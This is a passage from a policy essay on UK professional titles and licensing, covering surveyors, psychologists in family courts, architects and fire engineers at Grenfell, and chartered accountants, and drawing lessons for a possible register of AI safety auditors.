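| Stage in 2025 | Number | Per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about members or regulated firms | 2,605 | 183 |
| Investigations opened | 622 | 44 |
| Tribunal cases | 52 | 3.6 |
| Sanctions the tribunal issued | 43 | 3.0 |

Each row of the table covers a different set of cases, since a complaint can take two years to reach a panel. RICS received another 3,883 concerns that did not relate to its members or firms. The board's report does not include the number of people RICS expelled. Each expulsion is a sanction, so the tribunal expelled at most 43 members and firms, or about one for every 3,300 members.

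Even a proper count of expulsions would include very different failings. RICS's *Decision of the Single Member of the Disciplinary Panel* (2026) is the notice expelling a member in Hong Kong for not completing or recording 20 hours of training. RICS published matching notices the same month for members in Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India, and none of the four was accused of bad surveying.

A low rate is equally consistent with surveyors behaving well and with clients rarely noticing bad work. The number of investigations also depends on where RICS sets its threshold. In 2025, as complaints were rising, RICS changed how it sorts them in order to settle more of them early. The best way to tell good conduct from poor detection would be to re-inspect a random sample of surveyed houses and count the errors. RICS made 612 support and review visits in 2025, but its report doesn't give the share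 that turned up serious problems.

### Who checks RICS

RICS both promotes surveyors and disciplines them. In its report, the RICS regulation board mentions working with "the representative side of RICS" on lobbying about insurance, while the board also sets the insurance rules that surveyors must follow. Members might reasonably want RICS to take their side, but their clients sometimes need it to act against members.

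The worst recent failure at RICS was in its corporate management. In 2018 the accountancy firm BDO audited how RICS managed its money and warned of a risk of "unidentified fraud, misappropriation of funds and misreporting of financial performance", according to Letting Agent Today's *RICS claims turning point after years of huge controversies* (2025). In November 2019 RICS dismissed four non-executive members of its management board who had raised concerns that colleagues had suppressed the audit report, according to the Fire Protection Association's *Top leadership resignations at RICS after damning report*.

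RICS later brought in a barrister, Alison Levitt QC, to examine what had happened. *Independent Review in Respect of the Issues Raised at RICS* (Levitt, 2021) concluded that RICS had been wrong to dismiss the four and that their concerns were legitimate. According to RICS's summary, Levitt traced the trouble to unclear responsibilities among the boards and senior managers, which left gaps that the chief executive and chief operating officer had become used to working in.

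An internal review had earlier sided against the four. Its conclusions had "already been decided" before it was commissioned, according to Estates Gazette's *Levitt's RICS report*. RICS's general counsel had passed much of the work to a law firm that used to employ her, and the firm never asked the four for their views. Property Week reported that the chief executive, the president, the interim chair of the Governing Council and the chair of the management board had all stood down by the time Levitt's report came out.

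Levitt's findings show that RICS's leaders could remove internal critics and that almost two years could pass before an outsider put the facts on record. She was investigating boardroom conduct, so her findings are not evidence that RICS was lenient with bad surveyors. RICS already had a separate regulation board by early 2020, but it policed surveyors and had no authority over how executives ran RICS.

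Levitt's first recommendation was an independent review of governance, purpose and strategy. RICS's *Update on Levitt Review recommendations* confirms that the Governing Council accepted this and the other 17 recommendations. Lord Bichard, a former senior civil servant, carried out the review over six months and received 564 submissions, according to the trade magazine FMJ. His report, which RICS published in 2022, raised again the question of how separate regulation should be from members' interests.

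RICS regulates its own members but has put independent people in charge of doing so. The Standards and Regulation Board has exclusive responsibility for standards, admission and discipline. According to RICS's *Regulatory Tribunal*, the tribunal operates at arm's length from RICS's investigators, under a presiding chair who is a lawyer and part-time judge. This is an improvement on surveyors judging one another, but the Governing Council still delegates the board its authority. RICS staff also decide which complaints go forward and pick the panel for each case from an approved list.

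In March 2025 Justin Sullivan, then president of RICS, referred himself to the board's regulatory team over his role as an expert witness in a High Court case, and an acting president took over. Letting Agent Today's *Beleaguered RICS president refers himself to standards aboard* (2025) reports that he referred himself after media coverage of the judgment. RICS's own staff therefore had to look into the conduct of its most senior member.

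Health regulators have an outside check that RICS lacks. The Professional Standards Authority reports to Parliament on the regulators' performance and can challenge lenient disciplinary decisions in court. For surveyors, the person who can ask for a tougher sanction is the chair of RICS's own Governing Council, and the Privy Council does not hear complaints about chartered bodies. A chartered body for AI auditors would be much smaller than RICS, and a few large firms might employ most of its members, so it would have a greater need for an outsider with the right to reopen its decisions.

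### What removal depends on

Removal depends on someone noticing the misconduct. RICS's own records showed that McMullan had never qualified and that Zimmermann had left the valuers' scheme, but in both cases the investigation followed an outside complaint. Sometimes the misconduct comes to light through the courts. In July 2026, RICS expelled a surveyor whom a Crown Court had convicted of nine counts of fraud almost exactly a year earlier.

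Home buyers are fairly good at noticing a bad survey, since they live in the house and eventually find the damp. An AI developer who receives a flattering safety audit has no reason to complain about it, and the people at risk may never see the report. A professional body that relied on complaints about AI safety auditors could go years without receiving one, so it would also have to check a random sample of audit files.

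A disciplinary panel also needs a standard to judge the work by. Dishonesty is easy to judge, because a lay panel can ask what ordinary decent people would think. That test was enough in the cases of McMullan, Zimmermann and a surveyor whom RICS accused of submitting an assessment of a building's external walls as his own when part of it was someone else's (RICS's *Decision of the Disciplinary Panel* (2026)).

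Incompetence is harder to prove than dishonesty. RICS can measure a valuation against detailed written standards that date from 1976, but a panel has no comparable document to consult if two AI auditors disagree about how many hours of testing a model needs. A chartered body could easily expel an AI auditor who invented a qualification, but it might have no basis for acting against one who ran weak tests in good faith.

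Finally, buyers have to check the register. Chan's firm sent McMullan work for nearly three years, and a search for his name at any point would have shown that he was not an associate. The register also has to be accurate. After a fraud case, RICS's regulation board recommended better checks on the information it holds about members, according to CLEAR's *Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors strengthens regulatory functions*.

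Even a careful buyer can be misled while a case is pending. Property Industry Eye's *Estate agency struck off by RICS for misconduct* reports that RICS says it can often disclose little before a hearing. RICS publishes the formal notice only two weeks before the hearing. Zimmermann's client complained in May 2024 and the panel sat in May 2026. Unless a panel suspends the surveyor in the meantime, anyone who checks the register during those two years will find a member in good standing.

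## Psychologists: when only some forms of a title are protected

Someone looking for a qualified psychologist has to know which of more than a dozen similar titles are protected, whereas a home buyer who wants a chartered surveyor only has to look for the word "chartered".

UK law protects nine forms of the title "psychologist". HCPC's *The professions* lists seven specialist titles (clinical, counselling, educational, forensic, health, occupational, and sport and exercise psychologist) and two general ones, "practitioner psychologist" and "registered psychologist", which only holders of a specialist title may use. Statutory regulation began in 2009. An unregistered person who uses any of the nine titles with intent to deceive commits a crime. An unregistered person who advertises "clinical psychology" without using a protected title may also be committing one.

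The British Psychological Society (BPS) awards another title, Chartered Psychologist, under its royal charter. It vets applicants, who need certain postgraduate qualifications. A clinical psychologist can be both registered and chartered, but a university researcher who never sees patients can be chartered but not registered, because the HCPC's register is for practitioners.

Anyone can use the other titles. HCPC's *Understanding the regulation of psychologists* confirms that the law does not protect "psychologist" by itself, or "child psychologist", "consultant psychologist" or "assessment psychologist". A parent comparing a child psychologist with an educational psychologist could not tell from the titles that only the second has to be on a register. "Engineer" is also unprotected, but clients are probably more likely to take "psychologist" as proof of training.

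Even the nine protected titles restrict only what people call themselves. An unregistered person may carry out the same assessments as a clinical psychologist and call the result a "psychological report".

### The expert in *Re C*

*Re C (‘Parental Alienation’; Instruction of Expert)* (McFarlane, 2023) concerned a court that had relied on a psychologist who held none of the protected titles. Sir Andrew McFarlane, who gave the judgment, was then President of the Family Division, the most senior family judge in England and Wales.

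The case concerned two children whose parents separated in 2014. At first the children lived with their mother and saw their father, but contact with him broke down in late 2018. In March 2020 a judge decided the court needed an expert to explain why the older child would not see or speak to him. The order allowed either a psychiatrist (a doctor specialising in mental illness) or a psychologist. After the hearing the parties agreed on a psychologist whom the judgment calls Ms A. The order mistakenly described her as "Dr A", and the court seems to have appointed her without seeing her CV.

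Ms A reported in October 2020 that the mother had alienated the children, turning them against their father. Four days later a judge removed the children from their mother's care. According to the mother's barrister, nobody questioned Ms A's qualifications until cross-examination at the final hearing in 2021. In June of that year the judge ruled that both children should live with their father. The judge relied on her own view that the mother's evidence was not credible, on a separate analysis by the children's guardian (who represents their interests in court), and on Ms A's report.

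In 2022 the mother asked the court to reopen those findings. Her main new material was a letter from Professor Wang, chair of the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK (ACP-UK). After examining Ms A's CV, Wang wrote that she was unregulated, had no recognised substantive postgraduate qualifications and "should not be calling herself a psychologist". The judge refused to reopen the case and ordered the mother to pay £20,000 towards the father's costs. The High Court gave her permission to appeal only because the use of unregulated psychologists was a matter of public interest.

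### The search for a rule that Ms A had broken

Five King's Counsel (senior barristers) appeared in the appeal for the mother, the father, the guardian, Ms A and the ACP-UK. The HCPC declined to take part. The mother argued that Ms A was not qualified to carry out the assessment, so the findings could not stand. The father's barrister replied that no law had prevented the court from appointing her.

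The ACP-UK went furthest, arguing that Ms A should not present herself as any kind of psychologist. McFarlane asked its barrister for a statute or regulation that said so. She could not name one at the hearing, so he allowed the association to answer in a short document. It filed 30 pages, largely a critique of Ms A's work, which he called an abuse of its permission to intervene. The association still did not identify a rule, and it conceded that whether someone can help a court as an expert is a question of fact, not law.

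The association's best argument concerned psychological tests. Publishers sell some tests to anyone but restrict others to buyers with particular qualifications, and for the most restricted group some publishers require HCPC registration or chartered status. Ms A was asked to assess the children's intellectual development, and the usual test for that, the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, is in the most restricted group. The ACP-UK therefore argued that she could not do what the court had asked. If the association described the system correctly, test publishers were in effect privately licensing a small part of psychologists' work. But the argument applied directly to only one of the ten questions put to Ms A, and McFarlane referred it to the Family Justice Council, an advisory body, to investigate.

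He dismissed the appeal. Guidance published after the original ruling could not disqualify someone courts had previously accepted. The other two grounds for the ruling, the judge's own view of the parents and the guardian's analysis, also stood without Ms A's report.

He also thought it would be unfair to decide whether Ms A was fit to practise from barristers' arguments alone. Such a finding could have seriously affected her ability to work, and in other professions a tribunal would make it only after a full hearing. Because David McMullan had enrolled as a trainee, RICS could try him for using false letters after his name. Nobody had equivalent power over Ms A, so her critics tried to use an appeal court as a disciplinary panel, a role it was not suited to.

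### Why the judge left the word to Parliament

McFarlane called the open title "unhelpful and potentially confusing", and contrasted it with medicine, where a court can assume that anyone called a paediatrician is on a register. But he considered any tightening a matter for the profession and ultimately for Parliament. A blanket ban on unregistered psychologists would have changed the law, which lets each judge hear anyone they decide is qualified to help by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education.

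A judge in one family's case was also badly placed to decide whether to restrict the title "psychologist". The ACP-UK was campaigning for a law to reserve it for HCPC-registered practitioners. That would take the job title away from the memory researcher, who cannot join the register and poses no obvious danger to patients. Parliament could exempt academics, but it would then have to decide who counts as one.

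McFarlane could, however, tell other judges what to ask. He said the court should always find out whether a proposed psychologist is registered with the HCPC, and a judge who appoints someone unregistered should explain why in a short judgment. Registration under a protected title should settle whether the expert is qualified to give an opinion within that field. He also suggested a template that would show an expert's credentials at a glance, perhaps with traffic-light colours, because judges and lawyers read a psychologist's CV as laypeople.

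### From guidance to a court rule

In September 2023 the Family Justice Council and the BPS issued new, non-binding guidance that courts should appoint only psychologists who are registered with the HCPC, chartered by the BPS, or both.

In *Re Y*, McFarlane (2026) returned to the subject in a case about the same expert, whom he now named as Melanie Gill. In 2019 a district judge had heard her evidence first, accepted it, and decided without hearing any other witness that he need not investigate the parents' allegations of abuse against each other. The children, aged 12 and 9, moved to their father and had no contact with their mother for more than five years. In January 2026 McFarlane set aside the key findings. He also corrected a claim that *Re C* had exonerated Gill, which the court heard she had made on social media. *Re C* had not examined her work in detail.

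This time he gave firm guidance that courts should not allow the appointment of a psychologist who is neither registered nor chartered unless there are clear reasons, for example that nobody suitable is reasonably available.

A rule about titles would not have prevented everything that went wrong in *Re Y*. McFarlane stressed that the judgment was not about Gill, who had no formal notice of the proceedings and took no part in them. He blamed every agency involved, including the court, the local authority and the children's solicitor. The fundamental error was accepting an expert's analysis before establishing what had happened in the family. A registered psychologist appointed at the same stage could have led the court to make the same mistake.

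The government had meanwhile started on a binding rule. The Family Procedure Rule Committee's *Consultation on the standards required for expert witnesses* (2025) reported that officials had considered various solutions and decided to change the court rules. The committee, made up mostly of judges and lawyers, writes the rules for family courts and a justice minister approves them, so no Act was necessary. UK Parliament's *Family Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2026 Work package* (2026) classes the new rules as a "made negative" instrument, which means they stand unless either House votes to annul them.

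Social Work Today's *New rules end use of most unregulated expert witnesses in family courts* (2026) confirms that the new rules on expert witnesses have applied since 20 July 2026. In children's cases begun on or after that date, an expert must normally be regulated by a UK statutory body, be on a register accredited by the Professional Standards Authority, or answer to an approved legal regulator. According to Bond Solon's *Only regulated experts permitted in children proceedings*, no court procedure rules had previously required expert witnesses to be regulated.

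A judge can still appoint an unregulated expert if no regulated one can resolve the issue, or if waiting for a regulated one would cause significant delay that harms the child's interests. The judge must then give reasons, including what the parties did to find a regulated expert.

The Bar Council, which represents barristers, doubted that the rule was necessary if judges followed the existing guidance. But judges did not always follow it. The Family Justice Council and the BPS had published a version of the guidance in 2016, four years before the court in *Re C* appointed "Dr A".

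### What the rule leaves open

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New family court rules spark hope* (2026) reported that the change would narrow the loophole but not close it. There are exceptions, and the definition of "regulated" is broad enough to include people on voluntary registers accredited by the Professional Standards Authority. The Transparency Project's *The end of unregulated expert witnesses in family courts* quotes Jaime Craig, the current chair of the ACP-UK, who expects this to keep the potential for confusion high. The project calls regulation through a voluntary register "largely toothless". The Family Procedure Rule Committee viewed these registers more favourably, arguing that people on them have to meet a set standard of education and conduct, and that families would have somewhere to complain.

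The definition does not mention chartered status. A chartered academic who is not on an accredited register would therefore need to fall within one of the exceptions, although *Re Y* treats being chartered as sufficient. The committee's test was whether an outside body oversees the expert, and a royal charter does not provide that oversight.

HCPC registration is only a minimum. The Transparency Project points out that it does not show whether a psychologist has the right clinical experience for a family case or understands how a court assessment differs from therapy. Sport psychologists and clinical psychologists are both on the register, but only a clinical psychologist is an obvious choice to assess a frightened child.

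Outside the family courts, little has changed. In July 2022 the HCPC wrote to the Department of Health and Social Care about the risks from unregulated psychologists, though it considers the choice of which roles to regulate to be the government's. Parallel Parliament's *Enact legislation to make psychologist a protected title* reproduces a petition asking for every use of the word to be protected, partly because of reports of inaccurate ADHD assessments. The government responded to the family court scandal by changing whom those courts may appoint, which does not help people who pay privately for an ADHD assessment. In July 2026 anyone could still use the title "psychologist".

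### A rule made by the buyer

Family courts should choose experts carefully, since they have written standards for them and can refuse to appoint one. The court in *Re C* was not careful, since it seems to have appointed Ms A before anyone had shown it her CV, but the CV might not have helped much. The mother's barrister described it as a confusing narrative of courses and other activities, and McFarlane concluded from the case that a lay reader learns little from a diffuse CV. A company reading an AI auditor's list of short courses and certificates would have the same difficulty.

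The courts solved their part of the problem by restricting their own choice of psychologist. Unregistered psychologists may still work for anyone else, so the rule is much narrower than a licence. It can still be effective because expert evidence in a children's case needs the court's permission, so a parent cannot avoid the rule by paying privately for a friendlier expert. An AI developer that commissions its own safety audit has no such constraint. An equivalent rule would have to come from whoever relies on the audit, such as a regulator or an insurer, or from a government department that makes a title a condition of its contracts.

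That buyer would also need a register to refer to. The HCPC had been registering psychologists for 17 years when the court rule took effect. The Family Procedure Rule Committee left divorce finance cases out of its proposal because some legitimate experts, such as those who value pensions, have no regulator to join. The final rules also exempt specialists in digital forensics, DNA testing, handwriting and toxicology. AI auditors have no regulator to join either, so an insurer that insisted on registered ones today would find nobody to hire.

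Once a register exists, an insurer could also copy the exceptions. It could accept an audit by someone unregistered if the developer records which registered auditors it approached and why the substitute is competent. This would let audits continue while the register is small.

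## Architects and fire engineers at Grenfell Tower

People who live in a block of flats can't turn down its architects and fire engineers the way a family court can turn down an expert before anyone relies on their opinion. On 14 June 2017 a fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a 1970s block of social housing in North Kensington, London, about a year after a refurbishment that added new cladding to its outer walls. The *Phase 2 Report* (2024) of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, concluded that the fire spread so fast mainly because the cladding panels had cores of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily.

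Architects and fire engineers both worked on the Grenfell Tower refurbishment, but only "architect" was a protected title. Fire engineers work out how fire and smoke will behave in a building and how people will get out, and anyone could call themselves one. One building is a small sample, but it allows a rough comparison of a protected title with no control at all.

### What the Architects Registration Board controls

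The Architects Registration Board (ARB) keeps a register of qualified architects that anyone can search online, according to its *What we do to regulate use of the title ‘architect’*. Registered architects must record their professional development each year. ARB's conduct committee can reprimand, fine or suspend an architect, or erase them from the register, for unacceptable professional conduct or serious professional incompetence.

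ARB relies on the public to report unregistered people who call themselves architects, and asks for evidence with each report. Companies House helps by asking for proof of ARB's permission before it accepts a company name containing "architect".

The rule is easy to get round. ARB's *Reporting misuse of the title architect* explains that the law protects only the word "architect", so the board cannot investigate anyone for using "architecture" or "architectural". Someone with no training can trade as an "architectural designer", and so can an architect whom ARB has struck off. A homeowner may well think an architectural designer is an architect.

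Designing Buildings' *The Architects Act* points out that people who are not architects commonly design buildings in the UK, and not all of them are avoiding registration. Many are architectural technologists, who specialise in the technical side of design and have their own chartered institute, CIAT. CIAT gives its members guidance, endorsed by ARB, on when they may use the word "architect". If the law also reserved the word "architectural", these technologists would lose their title along with untrained people who use the word.

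### Who held a registered title

The Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which ran the tower for the council, hired the architectural practice Studio E in 2012 and took on Exova, a fire safety consultancy, as its fire engineer. The Inquiry set out the background of the people who did the work:

| Person | Role in the refurbishment | Registered architect? | Other background |
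|---|---|---|---|
| Andrzej Kuszell | Studio E's founding director; took part in design reviews | Yes | Mostly schools, sports and leisure centres |
| Bruce Sounes | Led the project for Studio E | Yes, since 2000 | One earlier overcladding job, on a leisure centre |
| Tomas Rek | Developed Studio E's specification in 2013 | Yes | Mostly education projects |
| Neil Crawford | Ran the project day to day from July 2014 | No | Degree and diploma in architecture, but not the final examination |
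| Terence Ashton | Led Exova's work from July 2012 | No | 25 years in building control; no formal fire engineering qualification |
| Clare Barker | Reviewed Exova's first strategy | No | Member of the Institution of Fire Engineers |
| Cate Cooney | Drafted Exova's first strategy | No | Eight years in building control |

Three of the four people at Studio E were on the register. Crawford was not, but by October 2015 Studio E had made him its "project architect", and a client would reasonably have assumed from that title that he was registered. The law does not require the person who runs a particular job to be registered.

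There was no title for the people at Exova or Harley to hold. Harley, the subcontractor responsible for designing and building the tower's new facade, had about 16 employees, none of whom had a formal qualification in facade engineering.

The client, the TMO, also had professional knowledge. Its first director on the project was an architect by profession, and its head of capital investment had been on the architects' register between 1987 and 1991.

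### What the architects got wrong

No one at Studio E had the knowledge or experience to overclad a high-rise building, which means fixing a new outer skin over its existing walls. The Inquiry accepted that architects often take on unfamiliar work, but they must then get specialist advice. Building Design's *Inquiry found practice fell “well below the standard to be expected”* summarises the Inquiry's findings on what Studio E did instead.

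Studio E, the architectural practice, specified a combustible insulation board, Celotex FR5000, without considering whether the finished wall would meet the Building Regulations, which require outer walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. Under official guidance, insulation in a building with a floor 18 metres or more above the ground should be of "limited combustibility". In March 2011 an industry body, the Centre for Window and Cladding Technology, had advised that mineral wool was the only commonly used insulation that qualified. In 2013 a contractor, Leadbitter, warned Studio E against combustible insulation, but the practice did not follow this up properly.

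Studio E was also careless about the cladding panels. Sounes did not carefully read the product's certificate, in which an approvals body described how it performs in fire. The certificate did not cover the panels used on the tower, which had a different colour and finish.

The insulation was already in the design in 2013, when Sounes and Rek were doing the work, so Crawford's missing registration cannot explain it. Sounes and Rek were both registered. Their training and examinations had not led them to check a material against freely available guidance, and the rules for keeping the title did not require them to show that they could clad a tower block before they took one on.

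Studio E criticised Paul Hyett, the Inquiry's expert witness on architecture, because he too had little experience of overcladding. The Inquiry rejected this, pointing to his 40 years in practice and his time as president of the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA). Studio E also argued that reputable architects had used similar materials on other buildings. If so, the mistake was common among registered architects, which reflects worse on the register than on Studio E. Hyett himself at first thought that an architect might reasonably have relied on the certificate's opening page, but he later changed his mind.

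Some of Studio E's failures came more from misunderstanding its own job than from a lack of technical knowledge. It assumed that subcontractors and suppliers would make sure the materials were safe, although its contract made it responsible. Inside Housing reported that one Studio E witness described his role as "architectural intent", which he eventually accepted meant roughly how the building looked. He also said that checking compliance was mainly a matter for building control, the council department that approves building work. After the TMO transferred Studio E's contract to the main contractor, Rydon, in 2014, the firm became more passive, although it still had a duty to ensure that designs complied with the law.

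According to Dezeen, the Inquiry concluded that other firms had also each "assumed that someone else was responsible" for matters affecting fire safety.

### The fire strategy that nobody finished

The TMO approached Exova for the fire engineering work, without holding a competition, because Studio E had used the company on an earlier project and people trusted it. The TMO wanted one fire safety strategy for the tower as it stood in 2012 and another for the tower after refurbishment. Exova finished the first but left the second as a draft.

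That draft suggested that the changes would have no adverse effect on fire spread over the outside of the building, and left the supporting analysis for a later version, which never came. Studio E's witnesses told the Inquiry that this statement gave them confidence in the design, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week five*.

Exova made errors of competence and care. Ashton had never read all of the main guide on testing cladding in fires, and did not think to do so before starting on Grenfell. Inside Housing's *What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry report said about the key players* reports that nobody responsible for drafting the strategy visited the tower, and that the Inquiry called Exova's attitude "wholly inconsistent" with the care that reasonably competent fire engineers would take. Barker had approved the earlier strategy as "fine" although it contained omissions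 and assumptions, according to Inside Housing's *Fire engineer signed off Grenfell assessment as “fine”*.

Gaps in Ashton's knowledge were only part of the problem. He knew that polyethylene burned easily and that combustible cladding did not belong on tall buildings, but he did not imagine that anyone would use panels containing polyethylene on one. When Studio E sent him detailed cladding drawings in October 2012, the architects still preferred zinc.

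The rest of the problem came from what Exova was asked to do. Exova argued that the TMO had asked it to consider only the conversion of the lower four floors into flats, and that the team dropped it in spring 2014 without asking it to complete the report. When Rydon took over the design, Exova remained a consultant to the TMO, and nobody cleared up the resulting confusion about its position. Ashton could not do highly technical analysis, such as predicting how a material would behave in a fire, and would have passed that work to colleagues in Warrington only if someone had asked for it.

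Supervision also failed. FPA's *Missing information and cladding revelations at inquiry* reports that Sounes admitted he "did not chase" Exova for a final report. He could not remember whether he had told Crawford the report was outstanding when he handed over the daily running of the project, though he remained responsible for supervising Crawford's work. Building control, the last check before construction, also missed the errors.

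The Inquiry did not accept confusion as an excuse, and found that Exova bore "considerable responsibility" for the tower's dangerous condition. A protected title would have addressed only part of the problem. If "fire engineer" had been a title with an entry test, Exova might have had to put someone better qualified than Ashton in charge, but that person could still have written a reassuring draft, waited for instructions that never came and moved on to another job.

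An AI developer could rely on an unfinished safety audit in the same way, by quoting an encouraging sentence from a draft and never commissioning the tests the draft listed as outstanding. A register of auditors would not prevent this, but a rule against releasing a model without a finished report might.

Professional discipline would come too late for a case like this. Studio E went into liquidation in 2020, according to Building Design's *Grenfell Inquiry report*. Individuals may face more serious consequences in the criminal courts. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police has sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 organisations, including the ministry responsible for building regulations.

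### What the Inquiry recommended

The Inquiry asked for much more change to fire engineering than to architecture. It recommended that the law recognise and protect the profession of fire engineer, and that an independent body set entry standards, keep a register and regulate members' conduct. It also called for more master's courses and an authoritative statement of what a competent fire engineer should know.

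A separate recommendation addressed the unfinished fire safety strategy. Anyone applying to build or refurbish a higher-risk building, broadly a tall block of flats, would have to submit a strategy written by a registered fire engineer before work began, then review and resubmit it on completion. Writing the strategy would be reserved to registered fire engineers, and applicants could not skip it because the building regulator would require it.

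The Inquiry did not propose a licence for architects, who already had a register. It asked ARB and RIBA to review whether the changes they had made to training since the fire were sufficient. It also recommended that each application for a higher-risk building include a statement from a senior manager of the principal designer, the firm in charge of design work, that the firm had taken all reasonable steps to make the design safe. This would make it harder for a firm to claim later that it was responsible only for how the building looked.

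The UK government responded in February 2025 in its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025). It accepted the recommendations on fire engineers in full, but promised only to consider how best to protect the profession. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) corrects an earlier official response, which had wrongly stated that applicants already had to submit a fire safety strategy. Applicants still do not have to submit one, though they must supply extensive information on fire safety in other forms.

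Work on the Inquiry's recommendations on architects has been slow. ARB has finished its review of training, but RIBA has not. RIBA has revised the standards for its final stage of training and plans a new professional development curriculum for 2027. It is piloting a competence test on climate literacy and developing another on ethics. Principal designers do not yet have to sign the statement the Inquiry wanted. The government is considering several ways of making senior managers accountable, and has paused work on a voluntary version.

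### Why fire engineers are to get both a title and a reserved activity

In *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (December 2025), the UK government said it will legislate to regulate both the title and the function of fire engineers. Only registered people will be able to call themselves fire engineers or do certain restricted work. The core of that work will be the fire safety strategy, including its design, delivery and periodic reviews.

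The decision followed the advice of an expert panel that met 11 times between April and December. The government gave public safety and professional accountability as its reasons. The Engineering Council's *Fire engineers authoritative statement professional expectations* describes the weaknesses behind the panel's advice: fire engineers enter the job through uneven educational routes, their skills vary, and there are too few of them.

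The case of architects shows why protecting a title would be insufficient. If Parliament protected only "fire engineer", a consultant could write the same strategy as a "fire safety designer", just as an unregistered person can draw up plans as an architectural designer. Restricting the work to licensed engineers would prevent this. It would also protect residents from a client who would rather hire someone cheaper, which was Friedman's one respectable argument for licensing.

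The new system will be stricter than many others when it begins, because existing fire engineers, whatever their experience, will have to show that they meet the regulator's standards. Someone with Ashton's background would not be able to rely on decades in building control.

The panel wanted the strategy to become compulsory for more kinds of building and infrastructure, and wanted fire engineers to review it while buildings are occupied. The government has promised to analyse both ideas further, including their cost to residents. It has not decided whether the rules will apply across the UK or only in England, or who the regulator will be.

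The Inquiry asked for an independent body, but the government is also considering whether to extend the remit of an existing regulator or professional body. The Transitional Board now advising the government includes ARB, the Engineering Council and the Institution of Fire Engineers. Any of them might want the role, so their advice on that point should be treated with some caution. Ministers setting up a register of AI auditors would probably also have to consult the organisations competing to run it.

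None of this is law yet. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) scheduled a public consultation on regulating fire engineers for the last three months of 2026 and the Act for 2027 to 2029, "when Parliamentary time allows". Regulations might require a fire safety strategy in 2029. More than nine years after the fire, anyone may still use the title "fire engineer" and write fire safety strategies until Parliament acts.

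The last step, requiring a registered fire engineer to write the strategy, depends on whether there are enough of these engineers. If there were too few, the legal requirement would delay building work, as the shortage of reservoir engineers threatens to delay dam inspections. The UK government is therefore offering universities £13 million to expand courses, fund master's students and support research, and may phase the rules in. It still expects to carry out all the Inquiry's recommendations by the end of 2029.

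### The argument over reserving more building work

The government may restrict who can work in other occupations after fire engineering. It has accepted a recommendation to license the main contractors on higher-risk buildings. It also plans to require fire risk assessors, who inspect occupied buildings, to have their competence independently certified by a body approved by the UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks certifiers. Construction Management's *Proposed building safety reforms revealed* describes fire engineering as the starting point for oversight of "certain high-risk professions".

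The housing ministry's *Call for evidence* (MHCLG, 2026) makes the case for going further. Membership of professional bodies in construction is often voluntary, and those bodies have little power to stop people from working after disqualifying them. Qualifications are often one-time credentials. Clients cannot easily judge the people they hire, and a failure may go unnoticed until it harms someone years later. The ministry sees a risk that existing standards give consumers "false assurance". This is a serious criticism of titles in particular, because a title may be worse than none if people think it means more than it does.

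But the ministry was collecting evidence and has not proposed reserving building design to architects. It plans to publish a strategy for the building professions in spring 2027, and has told firms it understands that any changes need to be proportionate.

RICS wants regulation to be proportionate and focused on outcomes. It argues that the government should build on existing professional bodies rather than duplicate their work, and cites arrangements like the one that already lets surveying firms do limited financial work under RICS's supervision. Building on existing bodies would be cheaper than creating a new regulator and would use people who understand the job. It would also preserve RICS's own role, and the weaknesses in RICS's governance are a reason not to accept its argument without an outside check.

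ARB (2026) welcomed the call for evidence and supports the outcomes the government has proposed for a new single regulator for construction. The government says the regulator will combine oversight of buildings, products and professions, but the law firm Gowling WLG says it is unlikely to start work before 2028. Professional bodies would keep a role in the new system. In *A single construction regulator*, the Institution of Fire Engineers (IFE) expects them to need effective disciplinary procedures and ways of sharing information with the statutory regulator.

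Grenfell is a better argument for reserving some tasks for licensed professionals than for reserving all building design. Studio E's registered architects led the design and specified the combustible insulation, so a law restricting design to architects would not have kept the firm off the job. It would have excluded technologists and engineers who design buildings safely, and it might have raised prices. A law could have closed a narrower gap, which was that nobody had to complete and sign an analysis of how the new walls would behave in a fire before the builders started.

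## Chartered accountants and company auditors: a licence added to a title

Company law requires an approved auditor to examine the accounts of most large British companies every year and sign a report on whether the accounts give a true and fair view of the business. Nobody had to complete a signed analysis of this kind for Grenfell Tower's new walls. The statutory audit is the closest existing model for an AI safety audit. The company pays for it, but lenders, suppliers and pensioners rely on the result and have no part in choosing the auditor.

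Anyone may call themselves an accountant, but only members of certain institutes may call themselves chartered accountants. A person or firm needs further approval under Part 42 of the Companies Act 2006 to carry out a statutory audit.

### What "chartered" adds to "accountant"

According to ICAEW's *What is a Chartered Accountant?*, anyone can legally call themselves an accountant without qualifications, training or experience. ICAEW's own members have at least three years' training, including practical experience, and must follow its code of ethics and keep their knowledge up to date. Those who offer services to the public need a practising certificate and professional indemnity insurance. ICAEW also reviews them under its Practice Assurance scheme, whereas the only routine check on chartered engineers is of their training records.

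Few customers seem to know that the law does not protect the title "accountant". British Business Bank's *Beware taking advice from an unqualified accountant* cites a survey in which only 18% of respondents knew this. The Institute of Financial Accountants, which ran the survey, has an interest in the result, but its chief executive conceded that few people set up as accountants without qualifications.

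No Act protects "chartered accountant" either. *Can anyone use the designation 'Chartered Accountant'?* (2020), a guide by the law firm Kingsley Napley, says that ICAEW's authority comes from the contract members enter when they join, and that it can do "very little" about an outsider who uses the title. That is too pessimistic, since ICAEW and two other institutes won a High Court injunction the same year. According to ICAEW's *Protecting the title 'chartered accountant'*, it receives complaints every week, often about former members, and usually asks the person to sign a binding promise to stop. If the person seems to break the promise, ICAEW may send agents to photograph name plates and collect business cards before its solicitors go to court. Someone who defies an injunction can go to prison, but ICAEW has to investigate the misuse itself before it gets to that point.

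The state protects the name "registered auditor" directly. The *Companies Act 2006* makes it a crime for anyone not on the register of auditors to use that description or imply that it applies to them. A court can impose a fine or a prison sentence. If the offence involves a public display, such as an office sign, the maximum fine grows with each day the display stays up. ICAEW passes these cases to the government.

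### Who may sign an audit

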